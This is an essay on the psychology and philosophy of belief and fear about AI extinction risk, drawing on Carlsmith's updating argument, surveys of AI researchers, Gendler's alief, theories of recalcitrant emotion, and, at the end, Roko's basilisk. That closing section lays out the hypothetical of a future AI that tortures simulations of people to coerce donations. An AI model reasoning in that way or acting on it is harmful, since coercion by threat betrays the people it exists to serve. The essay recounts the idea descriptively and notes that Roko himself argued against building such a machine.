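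The anthropologist Dan Sperber distinguished intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. An intuitive belief, such as the belief that there is a step ahead, comes from perception or from inferences a person makes without noticing, and the person acts on it at once. A person holds a reflective belief because some further belief supports it, such as "my teacher says so" or "the argument is sound". A reflective belief can be sincere even when the believer only half understands it. In one of Sperber's examples, a teacher tells a girl that there are male and female plants. She trusts the teacher and repeats the sentence, but she knows about males and females from people and animals, and she can't see how the distinction would apply to a plant.

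Carlsmith was in a similar position when he started working on AI risk. He accepted the argument but had no idea what to expect if it was right. When he thought about nuclear war, he imagined charred cities and starvation, but for AI he had only nanobots, which he found hard to imagine. Late one night at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, he asked someone how to picture an AI killing everyone, and the answer was "whirling knives".

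Some philosophers think that cases like these count against the whole idea of belief. Jenson (2015) cites psychological studies in which people's reports and their non-verbal behaviour indicate very different beliefs, and argues that "belief" is a candidate for elimination from science. The evidence also fits a milder view, that belief consists of several dispositions that usually occur together. On that view, we can still usefully say that somebody believes there is a step ahead, but for extinction by AI it is better to describe separately what the person asserts, expects, feels and does.

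### What a stated extinction probability expresses

In September 2026, after a colleague resigned, a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). A number like that might be an actual degree of belief, which would also guide the speaker's bets and plans. It might instead reflect how persuasive the arguments seemed that day, or be a way of saying that the risk is too big to ignore.

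Some probabilities that people state clearly aren't credences. Carlsmith imagines someone being pressed for the probability that the next US president will be a potato. The person says one in 10^50, then changes it to one in 10^40, which is ten billion times larger. It would be silly to ask what new evidence prompted the change. Carlsmith's own concern about AI also varies. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others he can hardly remember why the argument seemed convincing. Katja Grace, who leads the research organisation AI Impacts, suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so the number they give depends on which part they are thinking about.

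Grace has run the best-known surveys of what AI researchers say. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. Nearly all estimated how likely "extremely bad" long-run results would be if someone built machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each also received one of three randomly assigned questions about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

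| What the 2023 survey asked about | Respondents | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome (e.g. human extinction), assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

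The answers are fairly but not entirely consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the correct answer to the third question can't be higher than the correct answer to the second, yet the third question's median answer was twice as high. The gap looks bigger than it is because people answer in round numbers. The shares who answered 10% or more were close for the two questions.

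Wording had a much larger effect on the dates. Respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but when the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain, and the survey's organisers don't know the reason either. The gap suggests that many respondents worked out an answer on the spot rather than reporting a settled one.

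In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers an open question about worry instead of probability: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand, giving each up to three labels (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of the answers.

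Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, grants in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group was worried about controlling future AI or aligning it with human values. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0% of the answers, the development of advanced AI for 2.0%, unspecified safety fears for 1.6% and human disempowerment for 1.0%. Even if all these answers were about the scenarios of Good and Vinge, and none had two of these labels, the total would be 12%.

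A median of 5% and a share of 3.4% can both be right. Somebody may give extinction a 5% chance, think it nearly certain that faked videos will damage elections, and name the videos as their top worry. The number of people who rank a worry first is also a poor measure of how many have it. For each of the eleven scenarios listed in the 2023 survey, more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern in the next thirty years. One scenario was a powerful AI whose wrongly set goals cause a catastrophe. The abstract of *What are AI researchers worried about?* therefore goes too far in saying that only the 3% who named existential risk first "prioritise" it.

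Another survey suggests that people don't choose their top worries by severity alone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three of 24 kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. The comparison is loose, because experts rated severity only for the risks they specialised in.

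The two results are harder to reconcile for anyone who weighs a risk by multiplying its probability by the number of people it would kill. By that measure, a 5% chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from faked videos. Either most researchers don't worry in proportion to expected deaths, or they don't use their 5% for anything outside the survey. The first is very likely true of nearly everyone, but there is also some evidence for the second. In 2023, 54% of respondents called the problem of machines that do what we ask for rather than what we want very important or among the most important in the field, yet respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

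### The dispute over the two surveys

The two survey teams have criticised each other. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk wrote the 2023 survey's questions, and that asking experts for a probability hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They think researchers have no special knowledge of the future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* concedes that AI experts may lack forecasting skill.

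Several researchers made related complaints in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. For some questions, respondents had to assume that a machine better than people at every task will exist, and Dietterich thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

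Dietterich's complaint applies only to the first question in the table above, because respondents weren't told to assume anything in the other three. The medians for those three were no lower than the median for the first.

Grace replied to many such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and most respondents received $50. She also points out that the UCL survey's response rate was only 4%, compared with 15% for hers. O'Donovan and colleagues give their rate as 7.6%, which counts everyone who began the survey. They invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, which is 4.3%, so Grace's figure is the fairer comparison. A low response rate doesn't prove that a sample is skewed, but it allows for more skew. UCL also offered no payment.

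Grace's best evidence against bias comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People with a passion for the subject can't have inflated this group's answers, and its median was also 5%. That makes it unlikely that worried researchers were heavily overrepresented in the survey, but it also supports Dietterich's point that most respondents weren't doing a careful risk analysis. A researcher who answers "5" without remembering ever having thought about the question is reporting an impression. Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, so further thought doesn't seem to overturn that impression.

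The *FAQ* also discusses whether people who say 5% might mean something far smaller. In a 2023 study by the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and colleagues, one group first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The same reduction would turn 5% into about one in twenty million. AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5, and that the effect had appeared in only one study. Both points are reasonable, but the study is still a reason not to treat anyone's 5% as very precise.

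Both surveys are also old for this field. In 2023, 35% of respondents said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In the survey Sandle reported, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing down or stopping. The questions and samples differ, but researchers may well have become more worried since 2023.

### Today's credence and tomorrow's

Suppose a man puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% today, but thinks there is an even chance that he will put it at 50% after seeing the systems of the next few years. These two views are inconsistent. Even if his estimate would otherwise drop to zero, the average of his possible later estimates is half of 50%, or 25%, so his estimate now should be at least that.

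Carlsmith built his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* on the rule that a person's credence today should equal the expected value of their credence tomorrow. That expected value is the average of the credences they might come to hold, each weighted by the chance that they will hold it. If a person has a chance *q* of moving to credence *a* and otherwise moves to *b*, their credence today should be *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

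The rule allows people to predict the direction in which their credence will move, though the LessWrong post on shock levels assumed otherwise. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that their credence is about to rise. The 99% chance of a one-point rise balances the 1% chance of a 99-point fall.

People should give at most a 1/*x* chance to their credence ever being *x* times as high as it is now, because a greater chance would push the average of their possible future credences above their current one. Someone at 1% should therefore be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million. Anyone with that credence should give at most a 0.01% chance to ever seeing evidence that would raise it to 0.2%. The same limit applies to pessimists.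 Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

Carlsmith suspects that many people break the rule because they answer from the gut, his word for what they viscerally expect (similar to the philosopher Tamar Gendler's "alief"). In his example, a person is 80% sure that GPT-6, which in 2023 was years away, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of doom at 50% once they see it, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their credence today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But GPT-6 is far away and hard to picture, so imagining it makes them only a little more worried. They say 20% instead of 50%, which gives a total of 18%.

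In principle such a person can lose money. Suppose they agree today that, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. The deal looks good, since they expect to value the ticket at $20. When the time comes they value it at $50 and have to sell it for $30. (Collecting on the ticket would be awkward, as Carlsmith acknowledges.)

He thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he published a report that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that someone would build the relevant kind of system by then at 65%. Together, these figures imply a chance of catastrophe of just under 8% if such a system is built. He was in effect predicting that, when faced with machines more capable than humanity in science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% confident of survival. He realised that he expected to be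 much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate.

People should sometimes expect to become more worried. Carlsmith credits Grace with the example of passengers on a river boat who face an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill everyone aboard, so the passengers' credence in dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. The passengers should be 80% sure that they will see no sign and that their credence will rise, but only to 10%. Someone who expects powerful AI to arrive and turn out harmless is in a similar position, and can coherently expect some years of mild extra worry. Passengers who jump to 50% when they see no sign have either learned something else or got their first estimate wrong.

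When two estimates conflict, it is impossible to tell from the arithmetic alone which one is wrong. Carlsmith warns against keeping a low estimate just to stay consistent, and says of his own change of mind that he may simply have been wrong the first time.

Ruth puts the probability of extinction at 1%. If she thinks there is a one in five chance that next year's evidence will bring her to 10%, she should already be at 2% or more. But she may instead be expecting another bad night, when 10% will seem about right. Carlsmith compares this to a person with a phobia of flying who knows that a crash will seem far more likely once they are on board. That person shouldn't raise their estimate now, because the rule applies only to changes of mind they expect to be reasonable. Ruth has to decide whether she will be better informed or only more frightened, and she can't work that out from the formula.

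Carlsmith usually sides with his later self, who will have more data and will have seen powerful AI systems up close, though he acknowledges that this is a judgement call. He will also take it as evidence that he worries too much now if he meets those systems and finds them less frightening than he expected.

### Whether the gut lags behind the argument

Most of Carlsmith's evidence that feeling lags behind argument comes from his own experience. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he first used one of the new ones. A friend once told him that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and Carlsmith agreed. Months later he saw a paper in which 25 artificial characters shared a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. The paper contained nothing he hadn't expected, but he felt himself take the idea that *we*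 live in a simulation more seriously. He also had a nightmare about the launch of a new AI, in which he thought "it's just like they said", as if he hadn't been saying it too.

These reports are detailed and believable, but they come from one person's memory, and people easily persuade themselves afterwards that they expected what happened. Carlsmith adds that gut reactions are sometimes too weak up close as well, because people encounter the frightening machine in the middle of ordinary life, in a flat where their back still hurts. If the theory fits both strong and weak reactions to a new system, neither reaction can be evidence against it.

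The surveys of researchers offer a rough check on whether seeing systems like ChatGPT and GPT-4 makes the danger feel real and raises people's estimates of it. Grace and colleagues questioned one group in the summer of 2022, before both systems came out, and another in October 2023, after they had. If so, the second group should have given higher estimates. It expected machines to outdo people at every task 13 years sooner than the first group had, but the median probability given for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

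This counts against the pattern as a general rule, at least among specialists, but the test is weak. Many of these researchers had probably used earlier language models, so ChatGPT may have surprised them less than it surprised others. A typed percentage also may not reflect what a person feels.

Since then, at least one leading AI safety researcher has moved the other way. In September 2026, Paul Christiano said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). His statement doesn't show that his feelings had been lagging, because he may have learned something he hadn't expected or, like the passengers on the river, come far enough to know that there is a waterfall.

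A better test would start before the release of a major new system. Researchers would ask people how capable they expect it to be, how afraid they are now, and what probability of catastrophe they would give if it proved that capable. After the release, they would ask the same people how afraid they are and what probability they now give. If Carlsmith is right, those who had predicted the system's abilities correctly would still become more afraid and would give a higher probability than they had said they would. If the cause is instead that people had underestimated the technology, both increases would appear mainly among those the system surprised.

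## Fear of something one judges unlikely or false

Someone who correctly predicted what a new AI system would do may still be more afraid once it is released. Philosophers have long discussed fears that don't match judgement, mostly with examples like high ledges, aeroplanes and horror films, and they disagree about what such a fear is. Their disagreement bears on Ruth, the librarian who puts the chance of extinction at 1%. Suppose she can't sleep after reading a story in which an AI system takes over and everybody dies, even though she gives the story only a 1% chance of coming true.

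### Alief and the glass floor

The Skywalk is a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon, with a drop of thousands of feet below. A reporter saw one visitor hold the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, not daring to move to the transparent middle. People who walk out there must believe that the glass will hold, or they wouldn't set foot on it, but many of them are still frightened.

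The philosopher Tamar Gendler used this example to introduce the word *alief*. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), she held that the visitors believe the walkway is safe but *alieve* something like "Really high up, long long way down. Not a safe place to be!" She defined a typical alief as a state of mind in which association links an image or idea, a feeling and a readiness to act. Something in the person's surroundings or thoughts sets it off, whether or not the person notices. On the Skywalk, the alief links the sight of a cliff, fear and a readiness in the muscles to back away.

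These links come from a person's experience or from evolution, so nobody can acquire or drop an alief at will. Learning that the glass floor is safe doesn't remove the alief either, but the alief can fade if someone crosses it many times, which Gendler describes as forming new associations.

People who write about AI risk have adopted the word "alief" in a looser sense than Gendler's. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, describes an alief as a belief-like attitude or expectation that can coexist with a contradictory belief. In Gendler's sense, the content of an alief is a cluster of image, feeling and impulse rather than a claim, so it can't include a probability. Someone who says he believes the risk is 1% but alieves that it is 30% is using the looser sense.

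Gendler also distinguished alief from real doubt, which she compared to playing Russian roulette. A person who leaves an umbrella at home may hesitate because it might rain, but visitors to the Skywalk aren't relying on luck. Ruth, unlike the visitors, does have a doubt. Her position is like facing a revolver with a hundred chambers and one bullet, which would make anyone somewhat afraid. Alief can explain at most the part of her fear that exceeds what she thinks a 1% chance deserves.

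### The sugar labelled as cyanide

Much of the evidence for alief comes from the psychologist Paul Rozin. In *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986) studied whether Americans respond to objects in ways anthropologists had described as magical, such as treating an image as if it were the thing itself. Rozin and Carol Nemeroff later described the best-known experiment in *Imagining the Impossible*, edited by Rosengren, Johnson and Harris (2000). Undergraduates watched an experimenter pour sugar from a shop-bought box into two clean bottles. Each student then received two labels, "sucrose" and "sodium cyanide, poison", and chose which bottle to put each one on. The experimenter stirred powder from each bottle into a separate glass of water. The students rated how willing they were to sip from each glass, and then the experimenter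 asked them to do it.

Most participants were more reluctant to drink from the glass with the "cyanide" in it, even though they knew that both glasses contained only sugar and admitted that the feeling had no basis.

Rozin, Maureen Markwith and Bonnie Ross changed the label in a 1990 follow-up, *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives*. One bottle of sugar was now labeled "not sodium cyanide, not poison", with a red skull and crossbones also preceded by "not". The other was labeled "sucrose, table sugar". The participants again chose where each label went, and the experimenter put half a spoonful from each bottle into a separate cup of unsweetened fruit drink. The effect was somewhat weaker than before, but people were still reluctant to drink from the cup with sugar from the "not poison" bottle.

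*Head versus heart* (Rozin, Grant and colleagues, 2007) later measured how far such reactions depend on how researchers ask about them. In the study, 152 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia answered questionnaires about two freshly laundered sweaters. A convicted murderer had worn one for a day, and the other had the words "convicted murderer" printed on its label. They rated how unpleasant it would be to wear each sweater, chose between it and an ordinary one, or said how much they would pay to avoid wearing it.

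| Form of the question | Reluctant about the sweater a murderer wore | Reluctant about the "murderer" label |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of pleasantness | 83% | 76% |
| Choice between two sweaters | 87% | 85% |
| Payment to avoid it | 34% | 31% |

Gendler wrote that people like the Skywalk's visitors, if asked to bet, will put their money on what they believe. The jurors mostly did this, but nearly a third said they would pay to avoid a few printed words. The payments were hypothetical, so the true share could be lower. Paying might also be sensible, because a person can want to avoid a bad feeling without being confused about its cause. Gordon Ingram, commenting on an anthropologist's Cognition and Culture blog post, *Do people ever engage in “magical thinking”?*, said he wouldn't want to drink from a cup labelled "vomit" because he correctly believed that it would make him feel bad.

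In the post, Pascal Boyer argues that participants in such experiments need not hold any magical belief. He thinks a specialised threat-detection system in the mind responds to the word on the glass and cannot take into account that the participant put the label there. Since the participant otherwise has no preference between two identical drinks, even a slight push is enough to decide the choice. This explains the choice of glass well, but it fits Ruth's case less well because she gave up a course she wanted to take, so her fear outweighed something she cared about.

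### Whether alief is belief, imagination or habit

Several philosophers have replied that Gendler gave a new name to something familiar. In *Against Alief*, Mandelbaum (2013) presents her with a dilemma. Either an alief can contain a complete claim, such as *that is cyanide*, or it contains only linked ideas, such as *cyanide, danger, avoid*.

If an alief can contain a claim, Gendler's definition doesn't separate it from a belief. The belief that there is a tiger in one's bed also comes with fear and a readiness to run, and it can be unconscious. If an alief contains only linked ideas, Mandelbaum says, it can't explain why people avoided that particular glass and not the window or the experimenter's forehead. He contrasts this with an experiment in which people holding warm coffee became friendlier in general, not just toward the coffee.

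Mandelbaum adds that people seem to reason from these states, which they couldn't do from linked ideas alone. Fans will pay a lot for clothing that a celebrity such as George Clooney has worn, but far less if it has been washed since. Nobody claims to believe that the cloth holds some essence of Clooney, yet the buyers behave as if they had inferred that washing removes it. He suspects that they have ordinary beliefs that are unconscious, badly founded, and contrary to what they say.

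The argument about the glass seems weak. A rat shocked by one lever will avoid that lever and not the rest of the cage, and we can explain this without crediting the rat with a claim about levers. The washing result is a bigger problem for Gendler, because getting from the laundry to a lower price takes a little reasoning. But the "not poison" label is a problem for Mandelbaum. If the participants' hesitation came from a belief that they could reason with, the word "not" should have made more difference. The two results may well come from different kinds of mental state.

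In *Thinking is Believing*, Mandelbaum (2014) goes further and argues that people can't consider a claim without believing it. Ruth would then have believed the takeover story as she read it and arrived at her 1% only afterwards. The experiments by Hasson and colleagues count against this, because participants apparently understood statements without either accepting or rejecting them.

In 2012 the philosophers Greg Currie and Anna Ichino denied that aliefs exist and argued that more familiar states, such as imagination, could explain many of the examples. Gendler had tried to rule out imagination in her original paper. The participants with the "not poison" bottle believed that it contained no cyanide, and the label invited them to imagine the same, so she asked how imagination could make them hesitate. She also pointed out that something is wrong when a person's automatic reactions oppose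 their beliefs, but not when a person imagines what they disbelieve.

Her reply is effective against the idea that people were imagining on purpose, but less effective if the image was involuntary, since a skull and crossbones could bring poison to mind before the reader takes in the "not". Ruth's mental picture of her children at three in the morning seems involuntary too.

Habit is another possible explanation. Gendler tells of leaving her wallet at home, borrowing cash from a friend at a conference, and then searching her bag for the wallet to put the cash in, just after explaining that she had no wallet. According to shizhenxie (2024), the philosopher G. Hubbs's *Alief and explanation* sorts Gendler's cases into those where habit overrides memory, those where appearances override evidence, and those where an earlier cue affects behaviour, and argues that more ordinary notions can explain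 each group. Gendler had already considered the worry that an alief is just a combination of simpler states. She answered that needing three words for its parts doesn't prove that there are three separate things.

The evidence for the cases that rely on earlier cues has weakened since 2008. Gendler cited an experiment by John Bargh and colleagues in which people walked more slowly to a lift after unscrambling sentences containing words like "wrinkle" and "bingo". She thought hundreds of studies had put the general phenomenon beyond reasonable doubt. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment with infrared timing and didn't find the effect, except when the experimenters expected it. The Skywalk and sugar examples don't depend on these studies.

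Eric Schwitzgebel would instead change how we describe the belief. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008), he discusses a person who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they weren't. He thinks such a person is in an in-between state, where it is not quite right to say either that they believe it or that they don't.

The philosopher H. H. Price described people who avoid walking under ladders but go straight under one without a qualm when they are late for a train. Gendler denies that her own examples are like this. She imagines a glass bridge over a chasm, with her child in danger on the far side. She would cross it, completely certain that it would hold, but she would still shudder, however much was at stake.

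Ruth has reactions of both kinds. Waking in a fright is like the shudder on the bridge. Abandoning a course is a considered act that fits into a longer pattern, so Schwitzgebel's description is more natural there. Glüer and Wikforss add a reason to keep the two apart. They argue that if alief is very different from belief, whatever it explains is no longer recognisable as intentional action. That is a good reason to look for another explanation of the abandoned course, though alief could still explain a shudder or a bad night. Albahari (2014) takes a similar middle position, accepting that alief is real but holding that it explains less than Gendler claims.

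### Recalcitrant fear and the view that emotions are judgements

Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists even though the person judges it unwarranted. The usual example is a nervous flyer who knows that planes rarely crash. Another is a reader who rejects the argument of Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people, but still dreads that AI.

Recalcitrant emotions are a problem for the old view that an emotion is a kind of judgement. The Stoics held this view, and Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum revived versions of it in the twentieth century. The objection runs as follows:

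1. To fear something is, at least in part, to judge that it is dangerous.
2. The flyer fears the flight.
3. So the flyer judges that the flight is dangerous.
4. The flyer also judges, sincerely and after thinking about it, that the flight is not dangerous.
5. So the flyer holds two contradictory judgements.
6. But a nervous flyer isn't contradicting himself, at least not like somebody who says that the flight is dangerous and not dangerous.

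Steps 3 and 5 follow from the others, so a defender of the judgement view has to deny step 4 or step 6. Denying step 4 means claiming that the flyer doesn't really believe the accident figures, although he quotes them correctly and would bet on them. Nussbaum instead accepts that his beliefs contradict each other. She argues that people often hold inconsistent beliefs, and that a childhood belief can persist alongside its adult replacement. Her reply is stronger if Mandelbaum is right that unconscious, contradictory beliefs are common. Critics answer that the flyer seems far less confused than her reply implies.

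Step 4 doesn't fit Ruth as it stands, because she doesn't judge that AI is harmless. But the strength of her fear raises the same problem. If fear is a judgement of danger, stronger fear should be a judgement of greater danger. Suppose Ruth's fear is as strong as she thinks a 30% chance would warrant. On the judgement view, she must then judge the danger to be about that great while also judging it to be far smaller.

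Perceptual theories of emotion avoid the contradiction by comparing fear to seeing. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads that point outwards on one line and inwards on the other. One line looks longer, even after you have measured them both. You aren't contradicting yourself, because the way the lines look is not a judgement. Philosophers such as Sabine Döring and Christine Tappolet argue that fear similarly makes its object seem dangerous, and that the frightened person need not accept that it is. Their theories reject the first step of the argument but keep the idea that fear can be accurate or inaccurate about its object.

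### Irrational or merely unhelpful

Comparing such fear to a visual illusion may excuse the frightened person too much. Bennett Helm objected in 2001 that nobody is irrational because a straight stick looks bent to them in water, but that fearing what one judges to be safe does seem to involve something irrational. We sometimes ask people to get over their fears, which we don't do with illusions.

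Michael Brady, who developed this objection in 2007 and 2009, argued that such fear is irrational because of how it directs attention. Fear keeps a person's attention on a possible danger and makes them look for reasons to think it is real. This is useful when they don't yet know whether it is. When they have already decided that there is no danger, fear keeps their attention on a question they consider answered. An optical illusion doesn't hold attention in this way, since someone who has measured the lines can look away and think about something else.

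Tappolet replies that we can retrain our emotions much more than our eyesight. If so, it makes sense to criticise people for a fear they could have unlearned, even though feeling it at a given moment involves no contradiction. On this view, recalcitrant fear is more like a bad habit than a mistake in reasoning.

In a 2003 paper, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson explained recalcitrant emotion without any hidden judgement. They treat fear as a motivational system that evolved to deal with threats and works partly independently of our conclusions. They also separate whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is good to have. Fear fits when its object is dangerous, even if being afraid makes the person's hands shake and so increases the danger. An emotion can also be the right kind but too strong or too weak. This seems true of Ruth's fear, since she judges that some fear of a 1% chance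 of extinction fits but that hers is too strong.

Brady's charge of wasted attention applies to Ruth more at some times than at others. Unlike the flyer's question, hers is still open, because news about AI arrives every month and some of it should change her estimate. Her own view therefore requires her to think about the danger again after reading a serious report. At three in the morning she has no new evidence and going through the story again can't improve her estimate, so her fear at that hour is unhelpful and, by Brady's standard, irrational.

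### Quasi-fear of a story offered as a forecast

Kendall Walton's 1978 paper *Fearing Fictions* describes Charles, a man watching a horror film in which a green slime destroys everything in its path. When the slime turns towards the camera, Charles shrieks and clutches his chair. His heart pounds and his muscles tense, but he knows the slime isn't real.

Walton concluded that Charles isn't literally afraid of the slime. Someone who even suspected it was real would think about calling the police or warning his family, and Charles does neither. Walton called Charles's bodily state and sensations "quasi-fear". Charles is playing a game of make-believe with the film, and his quasi-fear makes it true within the game that he is afraid. Gendler explains the case by alief, saying that Charles believes he is sitting safely in a cinema but alieves a dangerous creature coming towards him. Peter Lamarque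 and Noël Carroll gave a simpler explanation in the 1980s and 1990s, that a mere thought can cause real fear. For example, people standing well back from a precipice can frighten themselves by thinking about falling.

Quasi-fear doesn't fit a forecast very well. A takeover story written as a prediction is meant to be read as something that may happen. Ruth reads it that way and gives it a 1% chance. She also passes Walton's test for real fear, because she thinks the danger deserves a letter to her representative, which is a modest equivalent of calling the police.

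But a forecast in the form of a story also contains many invented details. It may name the month when the machines take over, quote a conversation between two engineers and end with a family in a kitchen. Ruth may give the general outcome a 1% chance and the kitchen scene almost none, yet that scene may be what she pictures at night. Her reaction to it could be quasi-fear in Walton's sense, mixed with real fear of the outcome it illustrates. She would find the two hard to tell apart, because quasi-fear feels the same as fear. Walton's test is of some help here. If she puts the story away and only unease and a plan to write a letter remain, most of what faded was probably a response to make-believe.

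### What each account predicts would calm Ruth

None of these philosophers wrote about a case quite like Ruth's, so the predictions in the table are extrapolations from their views. The predictions concern only the part of her fear that she considers excessive. The part she thinks a 1% chance deserves should change only if that chance changes or she changes her mind about how much fear it deserves.

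| Account | What the excess fear is | What should calm her |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions as judgements | A judgement that the danger is far greater than 1% suggests | An argument that fully convinces her |
| Mandelbaum's unconscious belief | A badly founded belief that contradicts her stated one | News that removes the threat by that belief's own logic |
| Schwitzgebel's in-between belief | Part of a mixed pattern of thought, feeling and action | Living more like someone who gives the story 1% |
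| Gendler's alief | A learned link between thoughts of AI, dread and an urge to protect her children | Fewer triggers, or meeting them often without harm |
| Uninvited imagining | A reaction to a picture in her mind | A different picture, or an absorbing task |
| Perceptual theories | An appearance of great danger that she doesn't accept | Learning over time to see the situation differently |
| Brady on attention | Attention held by a question she has answered for now | Leaving the question closed until there is news |
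| Walton's quasi-fear | A bodily response to make-believe | Putting the story away |

The accounts differ most clearly on whether argument should reduce the fear. Suppose a friend shows Ruth a flaw in the story, and her estimate drops from 1% to 0.1%. Her fear should drop too if it is a judgement, but if it is an alief or something like an illusion, she should still wake at three as before. A sleepless night after the friend's visit would be only weak evidence for alief, though, since fear generally responds little to changes in probability.

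A change in the news could test Mandelbaum's suggestion. Suppose the story is about a particular company, which then goes bankrupt. Ruth knows that its rivals will carry on, so her estimate stays at 1%. If she sleeps better anyway, her fear has responded to reasoning about the story, much as buyers become less interested in a celebrity's clothing when they hear it has been washed. A fear made up only of associations with AI in general should stay the same.

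The wording of reassurance should matter too. If Ruth's fear behaves like the reluctance to drink the sugar that was "not poison", telling her that AI will not kill her children may do little good, because the sentence still puts AI, killing and her children together. Telling her that her children will probably grow up and have jobs should work better. On the judgement view, the two sentences should help about equally if she finds them equally convincing. Researchers could easily test this by giving many worried readers one sentence or the other.

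Repetition would be the most informative test, because rereading the takeover story gives Ruth practice but almost no evidence about extinction. On the Skywalk, each safe crossing gives a visitor both practice and a little more evidence that the floor holds, so a fear that fades there could be either an alief or a belief. If Ruth rereads the story every night for a month and her dread fades while her estimate stays at 1%, belief is a poor explanation of the dread. Repetition may also reduce the fear that she thinks the danger deserves, in which case she would sleep through the night but might never write to her representative.

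## Roko's basilisk and the people it frightened

Ruth is invented, but some real people have said that an AI scenario frightened them even though they thought it was silly. The best-known cases involve Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but did too little to help create it. A LessWrong user called Roko posted the argument in July 2010. Yudkowsky, who founded the site, deleted the post within hours and banned the subject for about five years. The deletion and ban helped make the argument famous.

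### The argument

Roko was a prolific poster and an intern at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). On 22 July he wrote about the guilt of donors who feel they should give everything they have to prevent human extinction. The argument came in a follow-up the next day. LessWrong's wiki and the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site often critical of LessWrong, both supply steps that Roko took for granted. With those included, it runs roughly as follows:

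1. People will one day build a superintelligence that acts on humanity's own values, in the form those values would take if people knew more and had thought for longer.
2. More than 150,000 people die every day, many of whom such a machine could save, and humanity might go extinct before anyone builds it. The machine would therefore want people in its past to have hurried.
3. The machine could work out who had known this and how much each of them had given.
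4. If people foresee that it will punish those who gave too little, some will give more. So the machine has a reason to be the kind that punishes.
5. The threat can only influence people who have thought of it, so they are the ones it would punish.
6. Anyone who understands the argument and keeps back some of their spare income therefore risks punishment.

In the usual version, the victims are long dead and the machine tortures simulations of them. This version also depends on the premise, which Yudkowsky accepts, that an exact simulation of you is you.

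Roko called such a punishment unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian". He was arguing that nobody should build a machine of this kind. Many journalists later mistook his post for an appeal for donations, an error that *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post from October 2015, corrects. Roko also suggested that worried donors could escape punishment by buying a lottery ticket. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so some version of the buyer wins. A buyer who had firmly resolved to donate the winnings would therefore have done their share.

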